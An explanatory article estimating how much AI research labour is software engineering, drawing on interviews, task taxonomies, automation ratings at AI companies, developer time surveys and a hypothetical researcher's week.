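# How Much of AI Research Work Is Software Engineering

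## The research loop at an AI company and the argument about coding

AI research and development is the work of designing, training, testing and improving AI systems. At the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, part of this work is scientific, such as deciding what to try and working out what the results mean. Another part is software engineering, which is writing, debugging, optimizing and operating the code and infrastructure that experiments and training runs need. AI systems now do a good deal of the coding. How much this speeds up AI research depends partly on how much of the work was engineering to begin with.

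AI research runs in a loop. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code), running the experiments, and analyzing the results, which suggest new ideas.

### One experiment, from idea to main training run

A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training run sets the parameters. Computers feed the model text, compare its predictions with the actual next tokens, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error (the "loss"), repeating this many times. The model's attention mechanism controls how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

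Suppose a researcher finds that her model puts much of its attention on the first token of every text, whatever that token is. This looks like waste. The attention weights must add up to one, so perhaps the surplus goes to the first token, where it does no harm, when nothing earlier in the text is useful. She thinks of adding a gate, a multiplier between 0 and 1 that can reduce the output of attention. The formula is Y′ = Y × sigmoid(XW), where Y is the output of attention, X is the model's current representation of the token, W is a set of new learned parameters, and the sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

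The researcher is invented, but the gate is a real one that Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested, along with many variants, in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They did the work mostly at the Chinese company Alibaba, and it provides some realistic detail for this example.

Before she writes anything, she has to decide whether to test the gate before the other ideas on her list. Experiment selection means thinking of experiments, deciding which to run and working out what their results mean. Research judgment, which many people in the field call "research taste", is skill at experiment selection and at setting research directions more generally.

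The researcher then has to write the code. The gate itself takes very little. As Raschka shows in a walkthrough of the code, Alibaba's version multiplies the attention result by the gate and passes it on. Most of the work is in what surrounds that step. She has to make the change work with the software that splits a model across many processors. She also has to remove parameters elsewhere in the model, because the gate adds some and a bigger model might score better simply because of its size. Finally, she needs a set of tests on which to score the two versions.

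She tests the gate on a small model rather than the company's largest one. In AI research, an experiment is usually a small training run that answers one question, and researchers call it an ablation when it changes one component and leaves the rest alone. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of training a small open model, describes a typical run: a model with one billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens of text for about a day and a half, on a single machine with eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation. The researcher launches two such runs, one with the gate and one without, on a computing cluster that many teams share. The cluster is a large collection of these machines with fast links between them.

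The gated model comes out slightly worse. Either the idea is bad or the code is wrong, and she can't tell which from the result alone, since a model with a bug will often train without obvious problems. So she forms a hypothesis about the cause, writes a smaller test for it, runs it, and reads the result. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a set of interviews with AI researchers, describes how a bug or an odd result in the middle of one experiment starts a small investigation with its own hypotheses and experiments. After two days she finds that a wrong starting value had left the gates almost shut.

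Bugs like this can go unnoticed for a long time. Hugging Face staff were about a trillion tokens into their main run when test scores showed the new model trailing an older one, little more than half its size, at the same stage of training. The loss curve had looked fine. The software that split the model across GPUs was giving each piece the same random seed, so pieces that should have started out different were correlated. Staff corrected a couple of lines of code and restarted the run from the beginning.

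With the bug gone, the gate beats the baseline. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because some improvements vanish as models grow. Hugging Face's rule of thumb is to reject any change that hurts a small model, and to test any change that helps one for longer on a model closer to the final one. Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants on models of 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters, and trained some of them on 3.5 trillion tokens.

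At that scale, keeping the run going becomes a job in itself. Processors fail and storage slows down. Someone has to set up checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, so that a crash loses hours of work rather than weeks. In a course for supercomputer users at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, Foreman (2026) set aside about half an hour for starting a training run and about an hour for keeping it going to the end.

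The larger run finishes and the gated model is ahead by a small margin. She now has to work out whether the margin is bigger than chance would produce, and whether it came from the gate or from the extra parameters. To check the second point, Qiu and colleagues also trained ungated models with parameters added in other places. They also tried the gate at five different positions to see which ones mattered. Thinking of a comparison that would expose a false explanation is harder to list as a task than making the charts, which is routine.

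If her colleagues are convinced, the gate goes into the main training run, the long and expensive one that produces the model the company will release. Alibaba's gate got this far; Alibaba Cloud lists it among the components of the Qwen3-Next models. Hugging Face's main run took 384 GPUs nearly a month, even though the model was small enough to fit on a phone. The team had run over 100 ablations along the way. A company repeats this loop constantly, and most of the ideas it tests are discarded.

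She spent much of her time on experiment implementation, which means coding, running and monitoring an experiment that someone has already chosen. As a first approximation, all of that is engineering and the rest is science, though the boundary differs between published task lists.

### Who does the work

Counting job titles doesn't help measure the engineering share of AI research, because the titles overlap too much. Research scientists usually have a doctorate and a publication record and work mainly on new methods, while research engineers are strong programmers with a solid grasp of machine learning who work mainly on making the methods run. But *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) reviews job descriptions and hiring practices and finds scientists who write production code and engineers who are first authors on papers. Anthropic gives its technical staff a single title. In its *Research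 Engineer* listing, OpenAI asks for people who can build very large distributed systems and write bug-free machine learning code, and who will also work on "the science behind the algorithms". One of Owen's interviewees thought that most AI jobs mix research and engineering whatever the title, and that people who do no engineering are nearly always managing people who do.

So the division runs through each person's working day, and anyone who wants to measure it has to look at hours or tasks.

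Coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are the newest addition to the research loop. A person describes what they want, and the agent edits the files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again over many steps with limited human direction. An agent can also run a small version of the whole loop. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left one running for two days to look for ways to train a small language model faster. It ran 700 experiments, and Karpathy then tried the 20 changes that had worked on a somewhat larger model. The agent chose and coded the experiments, but a human had picked the goal, and each experiment needed little compute and had a clear score.

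### The argument in four premises

Many people expect coding agents to speed up AI progress a great deal. The reasoning behind this is pretty simple:

1. A large share of AI research labor is software engineering.
2. AI can do that share.
3. The hours this frees become more research.
4. More research means faster AI progress.

If all four premises hold, faster progress yields better AI systems, which then do still more of the research, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026), covering OpenAI's plans in September, reported that some people hope this process will bring a breakthrough on AI safety, while many safety experts fear an "intelligence explosion" in which AI capabilities outrun human control. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* posting is for a team that works directly on recursive self-improvement. It therefore matters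 whether the premises are true, and also what amounts they refer to, since each leaves a quantity unspecified. For example, "large share" could mean 30% of hours or 80%.

The first premise is about time, so the evidence is time records, surveys and interviews. Chan and colleagues propose software that logs how researchers divide their days. But the argument depends on the coding share, the fraction of working hours that went to software engineering before AI tools arrived. Logs started today would measure days that the tools have already changed, and people's memories of how they worked three years ago won't become more accurate with time.

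Evidence on the second premise comes from evaluations that give an agent a programming or research task and check the result, and from companies' own records of whether agents finish the work that staff give them. Evaluations tend to use tidy tasks. Chan and colleagues point out that real research has vaguer goals, longer horizons and more coordination between projects, so a high score may show that an agent can do the well-defined part of an engineer's job, but not whether it can do the rest.

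The third premise is easy to overlook because it seems like simple arithmetic, but an agent that saves a researcher four hours may not give her four more hours for research. She may spend two of them checking the agent's code. She may also write programs that weren't worth writing before, which are nice to have but answer no research question. The best evidence would come from trials in which people do comparable research tasks with and without AI help. Staff surveys are cheaper, but they rely on people's judgments of their own productivity.

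Testing the fourth premise requires a measure of progress itself. One possible measure is compute efficiency. If reaching a given test score takes half as much computation this year as last year, methods have become twice as efficient. A jump in the rate of improvement after agents arrived would support the premise, but companies have also been hiring people and buying chips, and the effects are hard to separate. The most obvious reason to doubt the premise is that experiments need computing power as well as labor.

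The conclusion could also be true even if the premises were false. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal from a research group that studies AI trends, covers the whole job, including decisions about what to work on. If AI systems became good at those decisions, they could speed up research even if coding took only a tenth of researchers' time, though such a small share would weaken the argument from coding.

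### Hours, code, research and progress

Arguments on this subject often confuse one quantity with another. For example, someone reports that engineers produce ten times as much code, then a few sentences later claims that AI progress is ten times faster.

Suppose a cook's job is to improve a restaurant's menu. In an eight-hour day she prepares eight trial dishes, each of which takes half an hour of chopping and half an hour of devising and assembling. The restaurant then buys a machine that chops ten times as fast as she does.

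If she keeps chopping for four hours a day, she'll have ten times as many chopped vegetables but the same number of trial dishes, because the other half of each dish still takes half an hour. If she chops only what she needs, a dish takes 33 minutes and she can prepare about 14 a day, roughly 1.8 times as many as before. The oven has room for only ten trial dishes a day, so four of the 14 have to wait. She would previously have ranked the two extra dishes she bakes below her best eight, so the menu probably improves faster than it used to, but by less than a quarter.

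The chopping time stands for hours spent coding, the vegetables for code, the trial dishes for research work, the menu for better AI methods, and the oven for the computing cluster. The restaurant could also improve its food by buying better ingredients, even if the cook never tried anything new. Similarly, AI companies train with more computing power, which is why AI capabilities as a whole can improve at a different rate from the methods.

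All the numbers here are made up. The machine would matter far more with a bigger oven, or if the cook had spent seven of her eight hours chopping. You can infer very little about the menu from the factor of ten without knowing the other numbers.

Code output can also understate research progress. Hugging Face rescued a month-long training run by fixing its random seeds, a change of a couple of lines that would not show up on a chart of code output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's account of how its researchers use agents, acknowledges that the amount of code a team generates is easy to count but hard to interpret, because nobody is sure how it relates to research progress.

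## Which research tasks count as software engineering

The researcher with the gated model spent two days searching before she found the wrong starting value, and until then she couldn't have said whether the search was programming or science. Any estimate of the coding share depends on how such hours are classified, and the people who have divided AI research into categories classify them differently.

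### The US occupational database

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks and ask which of them a machine can do. In the United States, the standard source is O*NET, a government database that lists the tasks and skills involved in about 1,000 occupations.

Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 major studies of AI and work and found that most draw heavily on the O\*NET database. Researchers typically score how much AI affects individual tasks or skills, then combine the scores into a figure for each occupation.

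The listed tasks are too broad for this method to work for AI research. The nearest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". As Epoch AI points out, nearly everything an AI engineer does involves software. Deciding to test the gate and correcting its starting value would both fit under that task. When a single task includes both coding and other work, even careful scoring can't produce a coding share by adding up tasks. This is a minor fault in a database that has to cover every job in the country, but anyone studying AI research needs a finer list.

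### Dividing up the loop

In 2024, Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and grouped the work they described into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analyzing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Owen then split the first four areas into eight subtasks and noted how easily the interviewees thought AI could automate each.

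*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses a much simpler division, splitting all of the work into experiment selection and experiment implementation. The forecast is part of AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The table places Owen's subtasks on the side where they seem to fit best.

| Subtask in Owen | Examples | Ease of automation, as seen in 2024 | Side of the two-way split |
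|---|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Research directions, ideas for improving a system | Harder | Selection |
| Detailed planning | Experiment plans, priorities, adapting known ideas | Unclear | Mostly selection |
| Prototype engineering | Writing code, trying a change to the model, creating a dataset | Easier | Implementation |
| Performance engineering | Saving memory or computation, preparing a system for large scale, improving a dataset | Unclear | Implementation |
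| Debugging | Reproducing an error, finding its cause, changing the code | Easier | Implementation |
| Organizing distributed training | Allocating computing power, writing launch scripts, tracing network faults | Unclear | Implementation |
| Monitoring training runs | Checking logs, spotting cluster problems, resolving them | Easier | Implementation |
| Analyzing results | Judging whether results support a hypothesis, working out why a system behaves as it does | Harder | Selection |

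Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to take over implementation first, because there is plenty of code to train on and code is easy to check, whereas nobody can quickly check whether an experiment was worth running. Owen's interviewees mostly agreed, but they were unsure about two of the five implementation subtasks. For example, much of what people know about running a training job across thousands of chips is never written down where a model could learn it.

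Results from 2026 suggest that they were right to separate these. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. Almost anyone would call both kinds of task engineering, so the second premise, that AI can do the engineering, can hold for one part of an engineer's work and fail for another.

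*ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search, reports a similar spread from another developer, using a different method. The model's developers agreed on ratings for how independently AI worked in each of 11 tasks, from 1 (basic assistance) to 5 (full autonomy). Deployment engineering got a 4, as did experimentation and monitoring. Designing model architectures and designing learning algorithms each got a 2, and everything else got a 3. These are one team's opinions of its own work, but they fit the order that Owen's interviewees predicted two years earlier.

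A two-way split also makes hours harder to count because, as Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge, the real process is fractal, with loops inside loops. Someone coding an experiment thinks of a feature, drafts it, runs it and decides what to try next, which is selection and implementation on a smaller scale. Every hour of engineering therefore contains a few minutes of something like research judgment. A usable boundary has to apply at one scale, and the experiment is the natural choice.

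Anthropic also names two kinds of work when it describes what its agents do as "research and engineering work" (quoted in Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). However, the company's figures for how much of its R&D is automated combine the two, so an outsider can't use them to work out how large either part is.

### Sixty tasks and six levels of automation

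The most detailed public list is the one that Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published through Epoch AI in June 2026. They compiled more than sixty tasks from earlier literature and brainstorming, and grouped them into six phases. OpenAI, which has since used the list to sort its own agents' work, summarizes the phases this way:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
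- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployment and outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

Each phase has subdivisions, which contain the individual tasks. The Run phase has three subdivisions: monitoring runs in progress, keeping the hardware of large clusters healthy and busy, and keeping the service that customers use stable. Epoch AI's team split a task if AI would plausibly automate two parts of it at very different times. They also made finer splits where a task needs research judgment, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be capable of that judgment.

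They considered arranging the tasks by stage of model development instead: pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), post-training (further training that shapes how it behaves) and inference. But a task such as writing code for experiments would then have appeared several times.

This makes the list useful for tracking automation but less useful for estimating what share of the work is coding. The Build phase is nearly all engineering, and Decide has almost none. Design includes both research ideas and engineering specifications. Run includes customer service infrastructure, which is engineering but isn't needed for experiments. The bigger problem is that the list doesn't record hours. If 35 of the tasks were engineering, engineering might still take up 20% of the week or 80% of it.

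Denain, Kwon and Ho also rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. They call the ratings quite subjective, and Epoch AI notes that its newsletter carries its writers' views rather than the organization's. Anthropic used the same scale in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The last column below gives the August results as Pistillo and colleagues report them, except for the level 3 figure, which was calculated by subtraction.

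| Level | Name | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing | Under 10% for levels 0 to 2 together |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of a task that a human drives and reviews | |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction, while a human makes the decisions and joins the pieces | Over 64% |
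| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a human supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

In February the share at level 4 had been below 1%. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the release by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic got its numbers. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them into a tree whose finest level has 378 categories. Its model Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

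The percentages may be unreliable because the model was grading its own contribution, and the sample could easily miss work that leaves little trace in documents, such as an hour spent thinking about a strange chart. They also measure how much AI does rather than how much of the work is engineering. A company could reach level 4 on 26% of its work by automating only engineering, or by automating part of every kind of work.

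Pistillo and colleagues point out that the taxonomy includes research decisions, such as which experiment to run next and what goes into the main model, but not safety decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. They also warn that an average can hide a line of research in which AI already leads every task. Neither problem matters much for the coding share. A bigger worry is that any list based on how people work today will become outdated as the work changes. Epoch AI gives the example of memos that summarize key takeaways, which AI systems might not need if they had other ways to communicate.

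### A narrow reading and a broad reading

None of these lists was designed to give a coding share, so the boundary has to come from somewhere else. Two readings of "software engineering" cover most of what people seem to mean by it:

- The narrow reading is writing and fixing code.
- The broad reading is everything between a chosen experiment and its result. It includes all the code, and also preparing data, launching jobs, keeping the cluster working and watching the run.

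The broad reading is close to what Kokotajlo and Lifland call implementation. Neither reading includes choosing the experiment or interpreting a sound result. Some kinds of work are still hard to classify.

Code that raises no error but gives wrong numbers is the hardest to classify. Owen's list puts finding the cause of an error under debugging, and deducing why a system behaves as it does under analysis. A researcher whose model scores badly doesn't know which she is doing until she finds the cause. The same two days of small experiments were debugging if she finds a bug, and analysis if the code is fine and her idea about attention was bad. The sensible rule is to sort the hours afterwards by what she found, and under that rule the two days with the gate count as engineering on both readings. But people who fill in a time log as they go can't follow the rule, and people who remember the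 same week differently will give different answers to a survey that asks about "debugging".

GPU kernels pose the opposite problem. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as attention, on the chip. Writing one is clearly coding, and the test of success is clear too: the new kernel should give the same numbers as the old one in less time. Yet designing one can take invention. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, computes exactly the same attention but arranges the steps so that the chip moves far less data in and out of its slower memory. Researchers rightly treated that as a research result. Both readings count kernel work as engineering, but that label doesn't indicate how difficult or original the work is. Kernel work also doesn't fit the picture of engineering as a service to somebody else's experiment, because a faster kernel is an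 improvement in its own right.

The lists' treatment of datasets differs slightly from common sense. Owen puts creating a dataset under prototype engineering and improving one under performance engineering, and Epoch AI puts datasets in the Build phase next to code. Writing a program that removes duplicate web pages is clearly engineering. But suppose a researcher reads 500 pages while working on a filter for "high quality" pages. If she is reading to choose definitions of quality, and her experiment tests which one produces the best model, then choosing them is selection. If a colleague has already settled the definition and she is checking that the filter follows it, her work counts as software engineering in the broad sense but not the narrow one, because she isn't writing code.

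An evaluation is a set of test questions or tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Writing the harness, the code that feeds questions to the model and collects its answers, is often tedious. It makes sense to count those hours as engineering, but not the hours spent deciding what to ask and what makes a good answer. Those decisions determine how every later experiment that uses the evaluation is judged, and bad ones can send a team in the wrong direction for months.

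Watching a run overnight is the easiest task to classify and perhaps the one that affects the total most. It involves little code and, when nothing goes wrong, little thought. It counts as software engineering only under the broad reading. Owen's interviewees described monitoring as time-consuming, and published records give some idea of why.

### What keeping a run alive involves

In 2022 Meta released a language model called OPT-175B, along with the logbook its staff kept during training. They trained it for about two months on 992 GPUs, spread across 124 machines with eight GPUs each. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) attributes at least 35 manual restarts to hardware failures and reports that staff swapped out more than 100 machines. For each manual restart, someone paused the run, ran diagnostic tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint.

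Sometimes the loss shot upward and the model stopped learning for reasons other than hardware. Staff responded by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. That is a decision about how models learn, and whoever was on duty had to make it under time pressure. So even the night shift involved some research judgment, though most of the work was finding broken machines.

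Two years later Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or to change a setting. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and roughly 78% of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Only three interruptions needed significant work by staff, and software handled the rest.

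*Revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters*, a set of notes on a paper about Meta's research clusters, describes an example of the ordinary software that people write to run such clusters. A program checks each machine every five minutes for a range of overlapping faults and reports its findings to the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. The notes also mention that many jobs failed because of the shared file systems they relied on. Someone has to trace that sort of problem by hand the first few times.

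The comparison between the two runs is rough, since the counts cover different things and "significant" is Meta's own word. Still, a run with sixteen times as many GPUs needed far fewer human interventions. People had to build and maintain the tools that replaced those interventions, so their hours moved from watching runs, which counts as engineering only on the broad reading, to writing software, which counts on both. The coding share on the narrow reading can therefore rise while the total amount of engineering stays the same or falls. This happened before coding agents could do much of the work, so the "before AI tools" baseline also varies with how good a company's conventional automation already was.

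### One week counted two ways

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the researcher with the gate works 50 hours a week and records them accurately. Only how the total changes matters here, not the specific hours.

| Activity | Hours | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading papers, meetings, writing up | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing and planning experiments | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing experiment code | 10 | 10 | 10 |
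| Making the code run faster | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Debugging | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Checking samples of filtered training data | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Launching jobs and dealing with cluster faults | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Watching runs | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Interpreting results | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 21 | 33 |

The coding share is 42% on the narrow reading and 66% on the broad one.

Suppose that five of the eight debugging hours were spent investigating the gate's poor score, and that the code turned out to be correct and the idea bad. Those five hours then count as interpretation. The narrow share falls to 32% and the broad share to 56%, although she did the same work.

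The total number of hours can also vary. When asked what share of their research is engineering, some people leave out meetings, reading and writing up because they don't think the question covers them. That leaves 42 hours. With the bug included again, the broad share is 33 out of 42, or 79%. So one person could report this kind of week as about a third engineering and another as nearly four-fifths, without either being dishonest or careless.

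The more useful reading depends on the tool. For an assistant that only suggests lines of code, the narrow share is the right one, because the assistant can't watch a run or replace a failed machine. Coding agents can now launch jobs, read logs and restart crashed jobs, so the broad share is the better guide to how many hours they could affect. However, the share and the speed-up have to refer to the same work. If a company finds that its staff write code five times as fast with an agent, that factor applies to the 21 hours in this week but not necessarily to the 33, because the agent may not help at all with problems such as a faulty network cable.

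## How much of their time researchers say goes to engineering

The hours in that table are made up, but Owen interviewed real researchers in 2024 with funding from the UK's AI Safety Institute. They described hypotheses as vital to a project but quick to form, and engineering and debugging as slow. A few also gave numbers, most of which are easy to mistake for estimates of the share of time spent coding.

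### Eight interviews

Owen looked for people who had published at leading machine learning conferences or had similar experience. Owen focused on those who had improved model architectures or training algorithms, found ways to get more out of trained models, or helped build large models. Candidates came from recent papers, professional contacts and referrals, and the final group had eight participants.

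Three of the eight worked at large industry labs or had done so recently. Two worked on open-source projects, one worked at a start-up, and two were graduate students. Six mainly did technical work themselves and two mainly managed. So perhaps three could describe recent daily life at the kind of company where the coding share matters most. But the descriptions are fairly close to the "before AI tools" baseline, because researchers in 2024 had assistants that suggested code but not agents that could reliably take over a whole task.

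In hour-long interviews, Owen asked participants to describe a typical day and their key tasks, then to predict how far AI would automate their work over the next five years. The longest part of each interview covered two test tasks for AI agents. In one, the agent has to replace a model's attention mechanism with sparse attention, which needs less compute because each token draws on only some of the tokens before it, then train the model a little more and measure its performance. In the other, the agent has to fix a timing bug between operations that run in parallel on a GPU. For each task, Owen asked how much of the participant's time AI could save by automating similar work.

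Owen's list of questions didn't include one about the share of the week spent on engineering. The numbers came up mainly in the discussion of the test tasks, where the question was about time saved.

Owen then looked for recurring themes in the answers, labeled each participant's answers by theme, and repeated the process with the follow-up questions included. This method, thematic analysis, is a good way to find out what kinds of work people do and where they disagree, but it can't produce a reliable average from eight conversations.

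Six of the eight participants stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses. Owen didn't estimate how much time this takes, because it overlaps with designing experiments and reading other people's work. All eight said that engineering and debugging are important and can be time-consuming.

This is less clear for senior staff. In a shorter version of the study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen writes that engineering was a core part of the work in all cases, even as people became more senior. The full report says "in most cases", and that more senior participants spent less time on engineering as they shifted towards managing other researchers. Both can be true if engineering remains central to a senior person's job but takes up fewer hours. The full report is the safer source for estimating a coding share, because that share is measured in hours.

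### What the numbers measure

The figure closest to a coding share is 60%. When Owen asked about an agent that could implement and run well-defined experiments, one participant said it would automate 60% of their time. This person had spent at least a month implementing different kinds of sparse attention, so the task in the question matched their job almost exactly. Someone who worked on training data might have given a much lower number. On the broad reading, though, the participant's total could have been higher than 60%. They also kept a big spreadsheet of planned training jobs and had to consult the scheduler's documentation to submit them, and it isn't obvious that the agent in the question would do this too.

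Another participant said debugging took "probably like 70%" of their coding time, counting everything after the code first fails as debugging. This doesn't show how much of the week went to coding. Debugging would have taken about 35% of the week if coding filled half of it, or 14% if coding filled a fifth. But the estimate suggests that how debugging is treated matters a lot, because most of the hours people think of as coding may go to finding out why something doesn't work.

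A third participant thought that an agent able to implement well-defined experiments would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Three days out of three months is about 5%. Their other answers suggest that they did more engineering than that. They described writing a first version of a program, timing it, and reworking the algorithm to make it faster, which is engineering on either reading, but they thought the sparse-attention task was too easy to represent the hard parts of their work. They wanted help with code that runs without errors but gives wrong results. They also argued that when you do something new, writing the code yourself is part of the research, because it makes you notice every decision.

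So the 60% and the "hours or days" could both come from people who spend their work weeks in similar ways. They may differ in how much of their engineering is well defined.

On the experiment task, five of the eight participants broadly agreed with the 60% answer and three with "hours or days". On debugging, six expected a meaningful speed-up and two were doubtful, but most were reluctant to express this in terms of time. Owen concludes that agents able to do such tasks might automate half of current work hours for some participants. This estimate is Owen's interpretation of how people described their time.

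One interview participant, who doubted that AI would help much, said that an assistant could bring at most a 20% to 50% improvement. That is a gain in output, and getting 50% more done in the same time is equivalent to doing the original work in a third less time. The estimate doesn't put an upper limit on the share of hours that go to engineering.

### Accounts from the companies

AI companies mostly describe engineering as a big part of research without saying how big. OpenAI calls writing code and running experiments "two major activities" of its researchers. Piskala quotes Anthropic as saying its engineers do lots of research and its researchers do lots of engineering.

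Piskala also quotes a new hire at Meta with the title of Research Scientist, who said the interview process was essentially the one for software engineers and the job was mainly writing software for internal systems and tools. This is a good reason not to estimate the coding share from headcounts. Suppose a company has 300 research scientists and 700 research engineers. If the scientists spend 40% of their time on engineering and the engineers 70%, the company's coding share is 61%. If many of the scientists have jobs like the one at Meta, it's higher. Headcounts can be used to weight each group's hours, but the hours themselves have to come from another source. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the number and seniority of their researchers by team, and note that personnel departments already have most of the data. These figures would help turn a survey of hours into a company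 average.

Staff surveys tend to measure the use of AI rather than the hours spent on engineering. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and conducted 53 longer interviews. In the questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, respondents reported how often they used Claude for debugging, refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and other tasks, from "never" to "daily". They also reported what percentage of their work had involved AI a year earlier, in bands of 20 points. The frequencies can't be converted into a share of the week, because someone who debugs with Claude every day might do it for ten minutes or for six hours.

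METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, asked 349 technical workers to divide their work time by activity. The survey ran between February and April and included 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. In its May write-up, METR focused on how much more value people think they produce with AI, and said it had not had the capacity to analyze the time allocations. Data from 71 researchers would be a big improvement on data from eight, but it would describe weeks that AI had already changed. METR also found its respondents largely through GitHub, academic directories and its own networks, rather than inside AI companies.

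*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) gives an hourly breakdown of a small pilot study in which AI agents generated multiple-choice questions. The project took about 80 hours of researcher time over ten days. About 42 hours (52.5%) went to building and operating the software pipeline, 10 to acquiring and formatting data, and 8 to framing the research problem. On the broad reading of engineering, which includes data work, the share is 65%.

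Engineering took this much time even though AI agents wrote all of the questions. But this was a single project outside the frontier companies, and the hours are approximate. It also took a lot of work to convert documents, split them into pieces and feed them to the models. The share of time spent on engineering would probably have been different in a study of why a trained model behaves strangely.

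### What software developers do all day

Even professional software developers spend most of their time on work other than writing code. For *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 484 software developers at Microsoft in India and the United States in the summer of 2024. They asked how many hours each developer had spent on 16 activities over the last five workdays. Coding new features took about 11% of the week, debugging about 9%, designing systems about 6% and reviewing colleagues' code about 5%. Communication and meetings took about 12%, more than any other activity. Ideally, the developers would spend about 20% of the week coding.

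Other studies of developers give very different totals for time spent coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on AI tools for programmers, summarizes some of them. Surveys with detailed lists of activities put active coding at about 11% to 16% of the week, while another study, which counted related work such as debugging and refactoring as coding, found more than 60%.

The narrow reading of software engineering covers writing and fixing code, which includes debugging and refactoring. So 11% is too low even for the narrow reading, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the share of a developer's work that coding agents could affect. The percentages Kumar and colleagues give for separate activities appear to be medians, so adding them wouldn't give a proper total either.

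It's hard to say how much of this applies to AI researchers. Microsoft's developers handled customer support tickets and security compliance, and the company was in the middle of a security push at the time. Researchers do little of that work, but they read papers and interpret results. There is still reason to be cautious about researchers' estimates, because a researcher who says that most of her time goes to engineering may be including meetings about the code and time spent reading documentation and reviewing colleagues' changes.

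### The shares that analysts assume

Anyone calculating how much coding agents speed up research needs a coding share, and without good data they have to assume one. Thomas Kwa used one half in a July 2026 note that METR published. Kwa calls this "roughly the median of what people I ask find reasonable", but says the figure is substantially uncertain and that a more thorough analysis should vary it. Kwa lists experiments among the things researchers do besides coding, so the figure fits the narrow reading better than the broad one. The people Kwa asked would presumably have given a higher number if running experiments had counted.

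Some forecasters give higher estimates. A 2025 forecast treated engineering as most of the labor in AI R&D and gave it a weight of 0.7, a value meant to be generous, in a formula for the speed of research. The weight was based partly on the view that engineering drives a lot of progress, for example through better research tools, so it is a judgment about how much engineering contributes as well as how much time it takes.

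These assumptions are reasonable, but they aren't independent evidence. The people behind them may have read Owen's interviews, or talked to the same researchers.

### Why the answers may be wrong

People are bad at remembering how they spent their time. In METR's survey, by far the most common sign of bad data was an impossible division of the working week, which METR flagged when the lower bounds someone gave for each activity added up to at least 150%. Some of these totals may reflect activities that overlap, such as watching a training run while writing code for the next one. Kumar and colleagues divided each answer by the total hours that person reported, which makes the shares add up to 100% but doesn't make the underlying memories more accurate.

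Errors in these estimates may not cancel out. Researchers are more likely to remember two unpleasant days of hunting for a bug than the ten minutes they spent deciding what to run next, and they may not count the thinking they did on the way home. They would therefore tend to overstate engineering and understate experiment selection, though this is a guess.

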